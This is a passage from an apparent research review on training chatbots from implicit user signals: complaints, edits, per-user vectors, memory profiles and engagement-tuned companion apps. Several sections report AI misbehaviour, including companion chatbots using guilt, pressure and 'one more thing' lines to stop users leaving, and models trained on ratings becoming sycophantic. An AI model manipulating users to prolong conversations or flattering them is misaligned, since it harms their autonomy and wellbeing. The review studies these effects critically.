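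With a judge that knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first and then fell, even when it could read the user's response. Over a year, the average dropped to 5.

A separate model that read only the user's messages did better or worse depending on how it handled politeness. One version counted messages such as "thank you so much for trying to help me!" as approval, although the user was giving up. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night because the model had trained on one to three failures mistaken for successes. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of the judge with access to the outcome. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22,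 even though few of their lessons were wrong. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the judge with access to the outcome, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline.

Interpreting a user's reaction correctly doesn't help if the user doesn't know whether the task succeeded. In a simulated customer-service task, customers could not see whether the agent had really changed their booking, and they thanked it sincerely either way. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Training on the accepted conversations reduced the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed from 23% to 4%. Training on true successes also lowered it, to 13%, so the failures in the training data explain only part of the drop. Real users often can't check a chatbot's work either, for example when they thank it for a legal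 or medical answer.

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). As Kongsilp points out, this is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on reading the user, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. However, the models mostly learned a narrow skill, completing a purchase, and the ones that collapsed had stopped buying anything.

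### Why the results differ

The studies measure improvement against different baselines. Liu's team tested whether complaints add anything to ordinary training on a stronger model's answers, and on WildBench they did not. Mistral trained on the content of complaints still scored 51 points higher than it did before training. DRIFT and both self-distillation studies report gains over the starting model. They also compare their methods with other training methods, but their main comparisons omit training on random prompts with good answers, the control that did best on WildBench in Liu's study.

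The methods also change different amounts of text. A rewritten answer may differ from the original in length, structure and tone, and a model that imitates it learns all of those changes, including any the user didn't ask for. Self-distillation acts mainly on the words that the complaint makes less likely. This may be why it could improve IFEval scores while Liu's rewritten answers hurt performance on precise requests. Many users complain because the chatbot ignored an instruction, and they want it to follow the prompt more closely.

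Filtering for conversations with clear feedback roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's gains from self-distillation. Liu's team also selected conversations with complaints, but their classifier made many mistakes, and even a genuine complaint may apply to only one user.

The number of training examples probably matters as much as the size of the model. When Kongsilp's models had to infer feedback from the user, they trained on at most six attempts on the first night, so a single mistake could dominate the training. Kleine Buening's team used about 50,000 exchanges, enough for random mistakes to cancel out, but not consistent ones, such as treating a user's thanks for breaking the rules as good feedback.

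Language models or automatic checks did nearly all the grading in the recent studies. None of the main results shows whether real users complained less afterwards, though Cursor did measure this for its coding agent.

### Learning from one person's complaints

All the training on WildChat and LMSYS is shared across users. Even SLIFT's second add-on, which determines whether a refinement is appropriate, uses only the request and the answer, with no information about who is asking, so it can't satisfy both a user who wants analogies and one who hates them.

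Self-distillation could also adapt a model to one person, by updating a separate copy using only that person's messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries. After 50 exchanges, the adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. After 200, it won more than 95%. When they reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Unlike the written profiles that Jin and colleagues use, this method requires separate weights for each person.

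The simulated user was unusually easy to learn from. The same language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the complaints used for training and judged the results, so the adapted model only had to match that one model's preferences. Simulated users also tend to give clearer feedback than real ones. When Li and colleagues had a language model rate follow-ups in two of their training sets, it rated 97% of the simulated ones as relevant, specific and actionable, but only 50% of those from real people.

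## Learning one person's preferences from edits and past conversations

If 60% of readers prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, a model that gives everyone the same kind of answer can suit at most 60% of them. A personalised model could suit them all if it predicted each reader's preference correctly, but it does better than the shared model only if its predictions are right more than 60% of the time. Most users provide very little data for making these predictions.

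Suppose someone sends a chatbot ten messages a day and reacts to one reply in a thousand, roughly the rate for hearts on Meta's assistant. They would react once every 100 days. If each reaction has a 70% chance of indicating the length the person prefers, a system that follows the majority of a person's reactions needs nine of them to get the length right for 90% of people. Collecting nine would take about two and a half years, and the system would learn only about length.

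Researchers and companies have tried to get round this shortage by learning from edits, sharing information between similar users, training on long conversation histories and keeping a written memory of each person.

### Edits as small improvements

People edit a draft to get a text they can use, so their edits are implicit feedback, but it is risky to treat the edited version as the ideal answer. Someone who wants an 80-word email may cut a 200-word draft to 150 words and send it. A language model trained to imitate the result would learn to write 150-word emails.

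Coactive learning assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced the idea in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), where one application was web search, with clicks revealing which results a user considered better. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, applied it to generated text. Let R be the value of a text to the user, which the system never observes. An edit is α-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best possible text:

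R(edit) − R(draft) ≥ α × [R(best) − R(draft)] − ξ

The term ξ allows for edits that help less than this or make the text worse. If the best email is worth 100 points, the draft 60 and the edited version 70, the edit has closed a quarter of the 40-point gap, so α = 0.25.

The main theorem concerns regret, the average amount by which the drafts fall short of the best text:

average regret ≤ (average ranking loss + average ξ) / α

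Ranking loss is the value the system misses by scoring its own draft above the user's edit. Rearranging the assumption shows that the gap to the best text is at most (R(edit) − R(draft) + ξ) / α. The system always offers the text it scores highest, so whenever an edit improves a draft, the system had ranked the two wrongly, and its ranking loss equals the improvement. If α is 0.25, there is no noise, and edits add 2 points on average, then the drafts are on average at most 8 points short of the best text.

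This guarantee is weaker for users who settle for a decent draft. If someone accepts a 90-point email unchanged, they close none of the remaining gap. The shortfall adds to ξ, so the system can keep writing 90-point emails indefinitely without violating the theorem.

Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoRLL, runs DPO with the user's edit as the preferred text and the model's draft as the rejected one. In ordinary online RLHF, the model writes both texts, so a good answer can be preferred only if the model happens to generate it. With CoRLL, the user can supply text the model would rarely have written.

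In the experiments, an "expert" language model, trained for each task on existing preference data, took the place of a human editor. In one version, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of each draft. In another, it generated several texts and returned one that was only slightly better than the draft. CoRLL learned from both. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 67% of the time when training used the slightly better texts, compared with 56% when it used ordinary comparisons. For a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. The summarising model did equally well with noisy feedback, even though over 35% of the supposed improvements were eventually worse than the draft.

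The simulated user in the experiments supplied tens of thousands of comparisons, so the problem of sparse data remains unsolved. A person who edits 20 drafts every working day produces about 5,000 comparisons a year and would need eight years to produce 40,000. CoRLL therefore looks more practical for a team or company with a common style than for one writer.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, suggest a way to use fewer edits from each person. An edit can serve as an example to imitate, as a preference for one text over another, or as a cost, measured by how much the user changed. They prove that each approach has different strengths depending on the user and the data. They therefore train several models on old logs and let a new user's edits decide between them. At step t, the system uses the model with the lowest value of:

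average edit cost so far − c × √(log t / times used)

The second part favours rarely tried models, and c controls how strongly. Choosing among four finished models takes far less data than training a new one, but it can't produce a style that none of the four has. This method outperformed learning from any single type of feedback, but again only with simulated users.

Real edits also contain things that a model should not copy. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies edits to hospital discharge summaries, using partly synthetic data. Training on the edited summaries without filtering could make a model add content that the patient's record didn't support, probably because doctors can add facts from memory, which the model can't distinguish from invented details. Preventing this required filtering out edits that the model could not usefully learn from.

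### Describing a writer's preferences in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model's weights alone and turn edits into written descriptions such as "bullet points, brief". Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When the user supplies a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar past documents and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
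2. A language model merges these into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the changes are substantial, the language model writes a new description that would explain them. If they are small, CIPHER keeps the description it used.
5. It stores the description with the document for next time.

GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences varied with the kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and playful storytelling for news. CIPHER had to work out which preference applied without being told the document's source. The table shows the total number of tokens that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents, using the best version of each method for each task.

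| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, continually updated | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown to the model | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference given to the model | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. For summaries, using a single description of the user's preferences for all documents was worse than no learning, because the simulated user wanted something different for each kind of document. Real people also write differently to a friend and to a manager, so a profile that lists only "informal" can make some drafts worse.

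The tests with people were small. Seven acquaintances of the researchers compared 15 pairs of summaries and favoured CIPHER over the method that shows past edits in 11 of them. Three others edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They changed about twice as much in CIPHER's summaries as in those written with the true preference. Nobody used CIPHER for their own writing, so it is unclear how well it handles preferences that people can't easily put into words.

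### A vector for each user

Li and colleagues' Personalized-RLHF combines a shared component with a personal offset for each user. It deals with sparse data by training on all users' choices at once. Ordinary RLHF trains a model π(y | x), which gives the probability of answer y to prompt x. Personalized-RLHF trains π(y | x, u), where u identifies the user. The system looks up the user's vector and places it in front of the prompt as ten artificial tokens. Training adjusts these tokens, which don't correspond to words, together with the model.

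The loss is a modified version of DPO:

−[ α log σ(D(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(D(0)) ]

D(u) = β log[π(winner | x, u) / π₀(winner | x)] − β log[π(loser | x, u) / π₀(loser | x)]

D(0) is the same quantity with a generic user in place of u. The first term fits the model to the person who made the choice, and the second trains the common vector that new users receive. α sets the balance between the two terms, and Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their simulated tests.

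Learning a separate offset for each person requires estimating many numbers from little data. With Llama 3 8B, which represents each token by 4,096 numbers, ten artificial tokens require 40,960 numbers per user. Li and colleagues therefore also tried building each user's vector as a weighted mixture of K shared vectors. With K = 10, the system learns only ten weights for each person, and data from people with similar tastes helps train the same shared vectors.

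In a controlled test, Li and colleagues relabelled the choices of ten annotators of Reddit summaries so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. The researchers count the empty summaries as correct because they are as short as possible. The result shows that the vectors captured the difference between the two groups, but also how badly a model can extrapolate from comparisons, since someone who always picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary.

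They then trained on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. These were real people, but they were paid and gave deliberate ratings, so the data are not implicit in the sense used here. Versions with user vectors won 62% to 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, as judged by GPT-4o playing the part of each participant. The test covered only 76 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points, and ties counted as wins for both sides.

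### Asking the same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the test that this research had lacked. They brought back 530 PRISM participants and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the PRISM ratings, one with a vector for each user and one with ordinary DPO on the pooled data. The third was the original Llama, and the fourth was Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt.

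| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| User vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Llama with a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personal vectors added about 1.5 points, which was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the participants' rankings. Each person had supplied only about 46 ratings, two years earlier, so more or fresher data might help. But the age of the data probably isn't the main problem, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still described them.

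Written profiles did poorly partly because people favoured longer answers and the models with profiles wrote the shortest ones. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues no longer found that people chose these models' answers significantly less often. The models were also Llama versions from 2024, and newer models may make better use of a profile.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall, but it identified a given person's favourite only 32% of the time, or 40% when it read that person's actual conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A simulated user can therefore help to show which method is better on average, but it is a poor way to check whether a system has understood one individual.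 This makes it harder to trust other studies of personalisation. Li and colleagues' GPT-4o judge, for example, had the same basic task, although it had more information, including the person's feedback on the conversation.

Participants' behaviour was not a much better guide to their preferences. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first and how much they wrote to each one. The favourite inferred from these signals matched the participant's stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time. A system learning from such signals would need many more observations than one learning from ratings.

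### Profiles from conversation histories

Jin and colleagues use WildChat histories to make written profiles, called personas, that record things such as a preference for answers with statistics. Their training method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), links each persona to particular answers in two ways.

One method, like DRIFT, uses DPO to favour the model's rewrite over the answer that prompted the user's follow-up. The other method works for requests that got no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them taking the persona into account, and the best and worst answers form a pair. Training with many personas teaches the model to write for different people, so it can write for someone new given only a description of them.

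The messages are implicit signals from real WildChat users, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama 3.1 8B to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. The users' complaints therefore refer to answers that are no longer in the training data. Llama generated the replacements with the surrounding conversation as context, which should reduce the mismatch but may not remove it.

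OpenAI's o3 model judged the results on later conversations from 100 users. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat ChatGPT's original reply. Every model received a persona before answering.

| Training | Fits the user | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6 | 40.4 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |
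| Reward model without the persona | 54.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| Reward model with the persona | 62.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 |

As in PRISM-X, most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the user. The reward model without a persona produced about 80% of the overall gain of the one with a persona. Adding the persona mainly improved how well answers fit the user, by about 8 points.

Feedback helped much less on standard benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the model trained on rewrites guided by feedback scored 51.2, compared with 50.0 for the model trained on rewrites that ignored it. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the content of complaints doesn't reliably improve answers to other people's prompts, though it may still improve answers for the person who complained.

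Using a reward model to filter out bad rewrites mattered more than any personal element of the training. With the filter, training on users' feedback improved the user-based results by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 without it. Data from 1,268 people with a few conversations each was more useful than the same amount from ten people. The model seems to learn the general skill of following a persona, which benefits from variety.

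Ten human judges also preferred the two RLHI models' answers to the original Llama's, 73% and 74% of the time. But they were rating replies to other people's messages, and they did not compare RLHI with the versions trained without personas. Their votes confirm that the training improved the answers but don't show how much the personalisation contributed.

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran another simulation of self-distillation, which needs no persona, introducing three preferences in turn for 500 exchanges each. Qwen3-8B learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones. At ten messages a day, each preference would take 50 days to learn, which is slow but possible for a regular user.

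### ChatGPT's memory

Companies mostly store information about a person as text and give that text to the same model that everybody uses. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming that gathers useful information from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new version, introduced in 2026, that uses this process to maintain the whole memory. After the trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

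Most of this information is implicit, as when a user mentions a camera while asking about lenses. Memory also needs far less data than training, because one remark about being vegetarian is enough to change every later recipe. It is better suited to facts and stated wishes than to tastes that people reveal only through their choices.

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts, follows known preferences and takes account of the passage of time, and reports improvement on all three. These tests check whether answers use the memory correctly, but not whether people are better off with them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined part of that second question in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind.

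In one study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed over the week, as did how close they felt to it, but repeated use explained more of this than personalisation did. The type of personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Five sessions provide little material for a memory, so a profile based on years of conversation could have larger effects.

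### What a profile reveals

The information that makes a profile useful can also be sensitive. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. For 35% of the users, at least one memory contained health information.

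OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as health or religion unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found that users had requested only 4% of the memories, while 7% contained data in the law's most protected categories. If the labels are right, at least 3% of the memories were both sensitive and unrequested. GPT-4o assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain. Some users may also have been glad that ChatGPT remembered an allergy without being asked.

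*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that a similar share of memory updates, 4.6% of 7,051, were requested, and contrasts this with OpenAI's statement that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". OpenAI also discloses that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so automatic saving doesn't breach its policy. OpenAI's idea of control includes being able to inspect and change the memory afterwards, while the critics care about who decides to save something.

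Users can now read a summary of what ChatGPT has inferred about them, correct or dismiss details, and say which topics it should raise. The summary gives only the highlights, so users have to ask in conversation for more. ChatGPT's settings have also included separate options for using saved memories and for referring to past chats. Written descriptions like CIPHER's are easy to inspect in full, but a user vector is much harder to check because people can't find mistakes about themselves by reading its 40,960 numbers.

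Deleting a memory may not help much if the old conversations remain available, since a model can infer the same thing again. In *IP-Dialog*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could infer 12 characteristics, including age, income, health and personality, from past messages. The best models did better than people. GPT-4o had written each exchange to hint at a particular characteristic, so real conversations are probably harder to interpret, though real users leave many more of them. Inferences that help a chatbot give suitable advice could also help somebody find and exploit vulnerable people.

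Tucker and colleagues argue that anyone collecting edits should make sure users understand that the data may be used for personalisation. They also warn that language models can memorise training data and leak it. Memorised data is harder to remove than a line in a memory file.

Participants in PRISM-X found personalisation more acceptable when it was based on ratings or stated preferences than when it was based on information such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits. The average scores were 74 and 53 on a scale of 0 to 100. Companies therefore face a trade-off, because people rarely bother to provide the information they are most comfortable sharing.

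### Can an accurate profile entrench a person's biases?

If a user often asks for arguments against a particular tax, a memory system might record that the user opposes it and lead with objections in later answers. The user's replies would then seem to confirm the profile. Dash and colleagues call the result a conversational filter bubble. Correcting mistakes in the profile wouldn't prevent it, because it could form even if the profile were accurate.

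One reply is that systems should personalise style but not facts. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared part of a user's vector can represent common preferences about factuality and safety, but their loss does not enforce that division. If somebody consistently chooses answers that agree with them, the personal part can learn to favour agreement. A developer would need to exclude such choices from the training data or test the finished model for changes in substance.

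Editable profiles help users who dislike what they see. They do little for users who think their bias is correct, although an instruction such as "give me the strongest opposing argument" could at least let them choose to see opposing views.

A model without user profiles isn't neutral either. Pooled training favours the majority's views, and in PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made models more likely to flatter users and agree with them. This happened in both the pooled model and the one with user vectors, so refusing to personalise would not have prevented it. Personalisation could still make it worse by showing a system which opinions to agree with.

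There is little direct evidence. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which tailoring political arguments to a person made little difference to how persuasive they were, and another in which tailored messages were significantly more influential. Both studies are about persuasion, but the worry here is that people will stop changing their minds. To test that, researchers would need to follow users for months, with memory switched on or off at random, and record how often they encountered good arguments against their beliefs and how often they accepted them.

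## Companion chatbots tuned for longer conversations and return visits

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and people use them mainly for the conversation itself. There is no purchase or finished task to log, so developers look at how long people talk and whether they come back. Chai Research, whose companion app had millions of daily users, published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023). The paper is unusually open about how the company turned logs of such signals into a reward model and what happened to usage.

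### Turning conversations into labels

Chai started with GPT-J, an open-weight language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. It then used best-of-N in live conversations, choosing from four candidate replies to each message. Users' behaviour therefore affected which reply they saw but didn't change the weights of the model that wrote it.

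The reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, estimates the probability that a reply is engaging, given the last part of the conversation. To train it, Irvine and colleagues automatically took a label for each past reply from the logs. They call these pseudo-labels.

| Pseudo-label | A reply gets 1 if | A reply gets 0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The user sent at least K more messages after it | The user sent fewer than K |
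| Retry | The user left it as it was | The user pressed the button for a new version |
| Star rating | The user gave it at least a set number of stars, out of four | The user gave it fewer |

With K = 2, a conversation with six replies yields four 1s followed by two 0s. Every conversation ends, so the last two replies always count as failures, even if the user had a pleasant evening. If a user writes "goodnight" and leaves after the chatbot answers "sleep well", that answer gets a 0, while an answer that keeps the user talking for another two messages gets a 1.

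The retry label has different faults. A user may request a new version of a good reply out of curiosity, and if a user quits in disgust without pressing the retry button, the reply is still labelled 1. Star ratings are explicit feedback, and the app requested them for only 5% of replies. They also vary little, since 84% were four stars.

### Longer conversations and more returning users

Irvine and colleagues first tested the reward models on conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. They randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and usually compared the groups after about 12 hours. A reward model trained on 12 million replies with continuation labels lengthened conversations by 51%, and one trained on the same number with retry labels lengthened them by 21%. Training on ten times as many replies added about 11 percentage points,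 while making the reward model ten times larger added 5.

The abstract reports a gain of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a differently trained version of GPT-J. The 70% may be a combined gain, since choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, and 1.51 × 1.14 is about 1.7.

To measure retention, Chai gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of at least 10,000 new users and recorded how many were still using the app 30 days later. The table shows the changes in retention compared with using no reward model.

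| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

According to the abstract, the longer conversations led to higher retention, but the two are only loosely connected in the table. Predicting retries barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention about twice as much as predicting continuation did. The margins of error on retention are around 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the retry label could be due to chance, but its lead over continuation alone probably isn't.

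These are relative gains, and the paper doesn't give the starting rate. If 10% of new users were normally still active after 30 days, a 30% increase would raise that share to 13%.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back. They did not measure whether users were happier, lonelier or glad of the extra time, or examine what the winning replies said. The content of those replies matters because continuation with K = 1, meaning that the user sends at least one more message, is nearly the same signal that made BlenderBot more provocative in Pang's tests.

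All of this was shared tuning. Chai's users talked to many different characters, but one reward model judged the replies for everybody.

### Why more time can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

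Their model splits the user into a considered self and an impulsive self. Applied to a chatbot, it works like this. The considered self gets a value v from each reply for as long as it wants to talk, and after each reply it still wants to talk with probability q. Each reply also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self ignores all this and carries on to the next reply with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness. On average:

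session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the replies the user really wants. The second covers those that come after the considered self has had enough, which cost W each and bring nothing. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1:

| Chatbot | q | p | Replies per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
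| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third chatbots both lengthen sessions by 60%, so an A/B test on conversation length would give the same result for both, even though one makes the user better off and the other removes more than half the value. With the last chatbot, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the considered self stops opening the app. A company that kept increasing p would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

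Replies that are hard to resist aren't always bad, because they may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, value peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and sessions last 6.2 replies. At p = 0.9, sessions last 14 replies and value falls to 0.5. In this case, value rises with engagement only up to the peak, and the session data don't show where that peak is.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

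In the model, engagement and value can diverge. Whether they do in practice depends on the product, and the best evidence comes from social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted behaviour such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers mixed these with the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed, and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

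People rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the plain timeline. If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated higher than one from the plain timeline about 52% of the time. People rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the plain timeline. The tweets it selected were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

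Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's choices to make readers feel happier and less angry, because platforms test how well their rankings retain users, and people should return to what makes them feel good. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Stated preferences are an imperfect standard too. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, the result was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Also, unlike a language model, which can write whatever scores well, a ranking algorithm can only choose among tweets that people have written.

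### What a return visit shows

A company could reply that it should count return visits instead of session length. Somebody who practises Spanish with a chatbot every morning, or who is housebound and enjoys the company, has good reasons to come back, and after a month they know what the chatbot offers. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this reply, since in it the considered self decides whether to open the app. Chai's results are consistent with it too. Avoiding replies that users rejected had little effect on conversation length but brought more people back. Meta later looked for a similar link between hearts and retention in its own assistant.

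But in the model, people return whenever a visit is worth more than nothing. The user of the third chatbot in the table comes back as reliably as the user of the first, even though each visit is worth 2 instead of 5. The company would see a problem in its retention data only with the fourth. Outside the model, people also open apps from habit or because of a notification, and the considered self may have little to do with those visits.

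The model also keeps W fixed, but a companion chatbot might change it. Suppose someone spends their evenings in the app and sees less of their friends, so the value of their other options falls from 1 to 0.5. The fourth chatbot, which they would previously have abandoned, is now worth (2 − 0.5) / 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 3 per visit. They start coming back, and retention improves, because the rest of their life has got worse.

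### Keeping users from saying goodbye

People often tell a companion chatbot that they are leaving, which gives it a chance to change their minds. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. They then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times per app.

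In five of the six apps, 37.4% of responses used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to prolong the conversation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a mental wellness app called Flourish, produced no such responses.

Chai had the lowest rate of clinging farewells among the five apps, although two years earlier it had rewarded its chatbots for keeping users talking, so such training doesn't inevitably produce them. The audit can't show where the other apps' lines came from. They could come from a reward model or the developers' instructions. They could also come from the script of a needy character, since on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random.

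De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six responses, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Response to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
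| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 |

The researchers put the largest increase at 14 times. Based on the averages in the table, the "one more thing" line multiplied messages by nearly 16 and time by six, or about 80 seconds in absolute terms. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after one of the five manipulative responses, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite.

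The friendly goodbye would nearly always count as a failure under Chai's continuation label with K = 2. Only the "one more thing" line drew more than two further messages on average, so a reward model trained on such data would score it highest.

In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and to criticise it to others, and needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. If people act on those intentions, training on return visits should discourage appeals to guilt and role-played arm-grabbing. It might not discourage farewells that play on curiosity, which provoked a negative reaction in only 4% of the conversations the researchers coded. The participants were also paid to chat with a companion that was new to them, and people may respond differently to one they have talked to for months.

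### Heavy use and loneliness

In a randomised study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

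People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less with other people. These associations are adjusted for people's starting scores, age and gender.

Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Daily use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes. Somebody whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for their loneliness in the first week wouldn't account for that. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers point out that the season or the holidays could be responsible.

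The randomised part of the study weakens the assumption that a more engaging chatbot is more harmful. People given the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text users, but they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. These advantages faded among heavy users. The comparisons are also not purely experimental, because they adjust for time spent, which the voice itself affected.

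ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and more than 70% of the participants had never used a companion app, so the study doesn't show how people are affected when a company trains a companion for engagement. In its own experiment, Chai randomly gave thousands of people a chatbot tuned for engagement and thousands more an untuned one, and followed them for a month. A short questionnaire at the end would have directly tested whether tuning for engagement affects loneliness.

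### What companies must disclose and avoid

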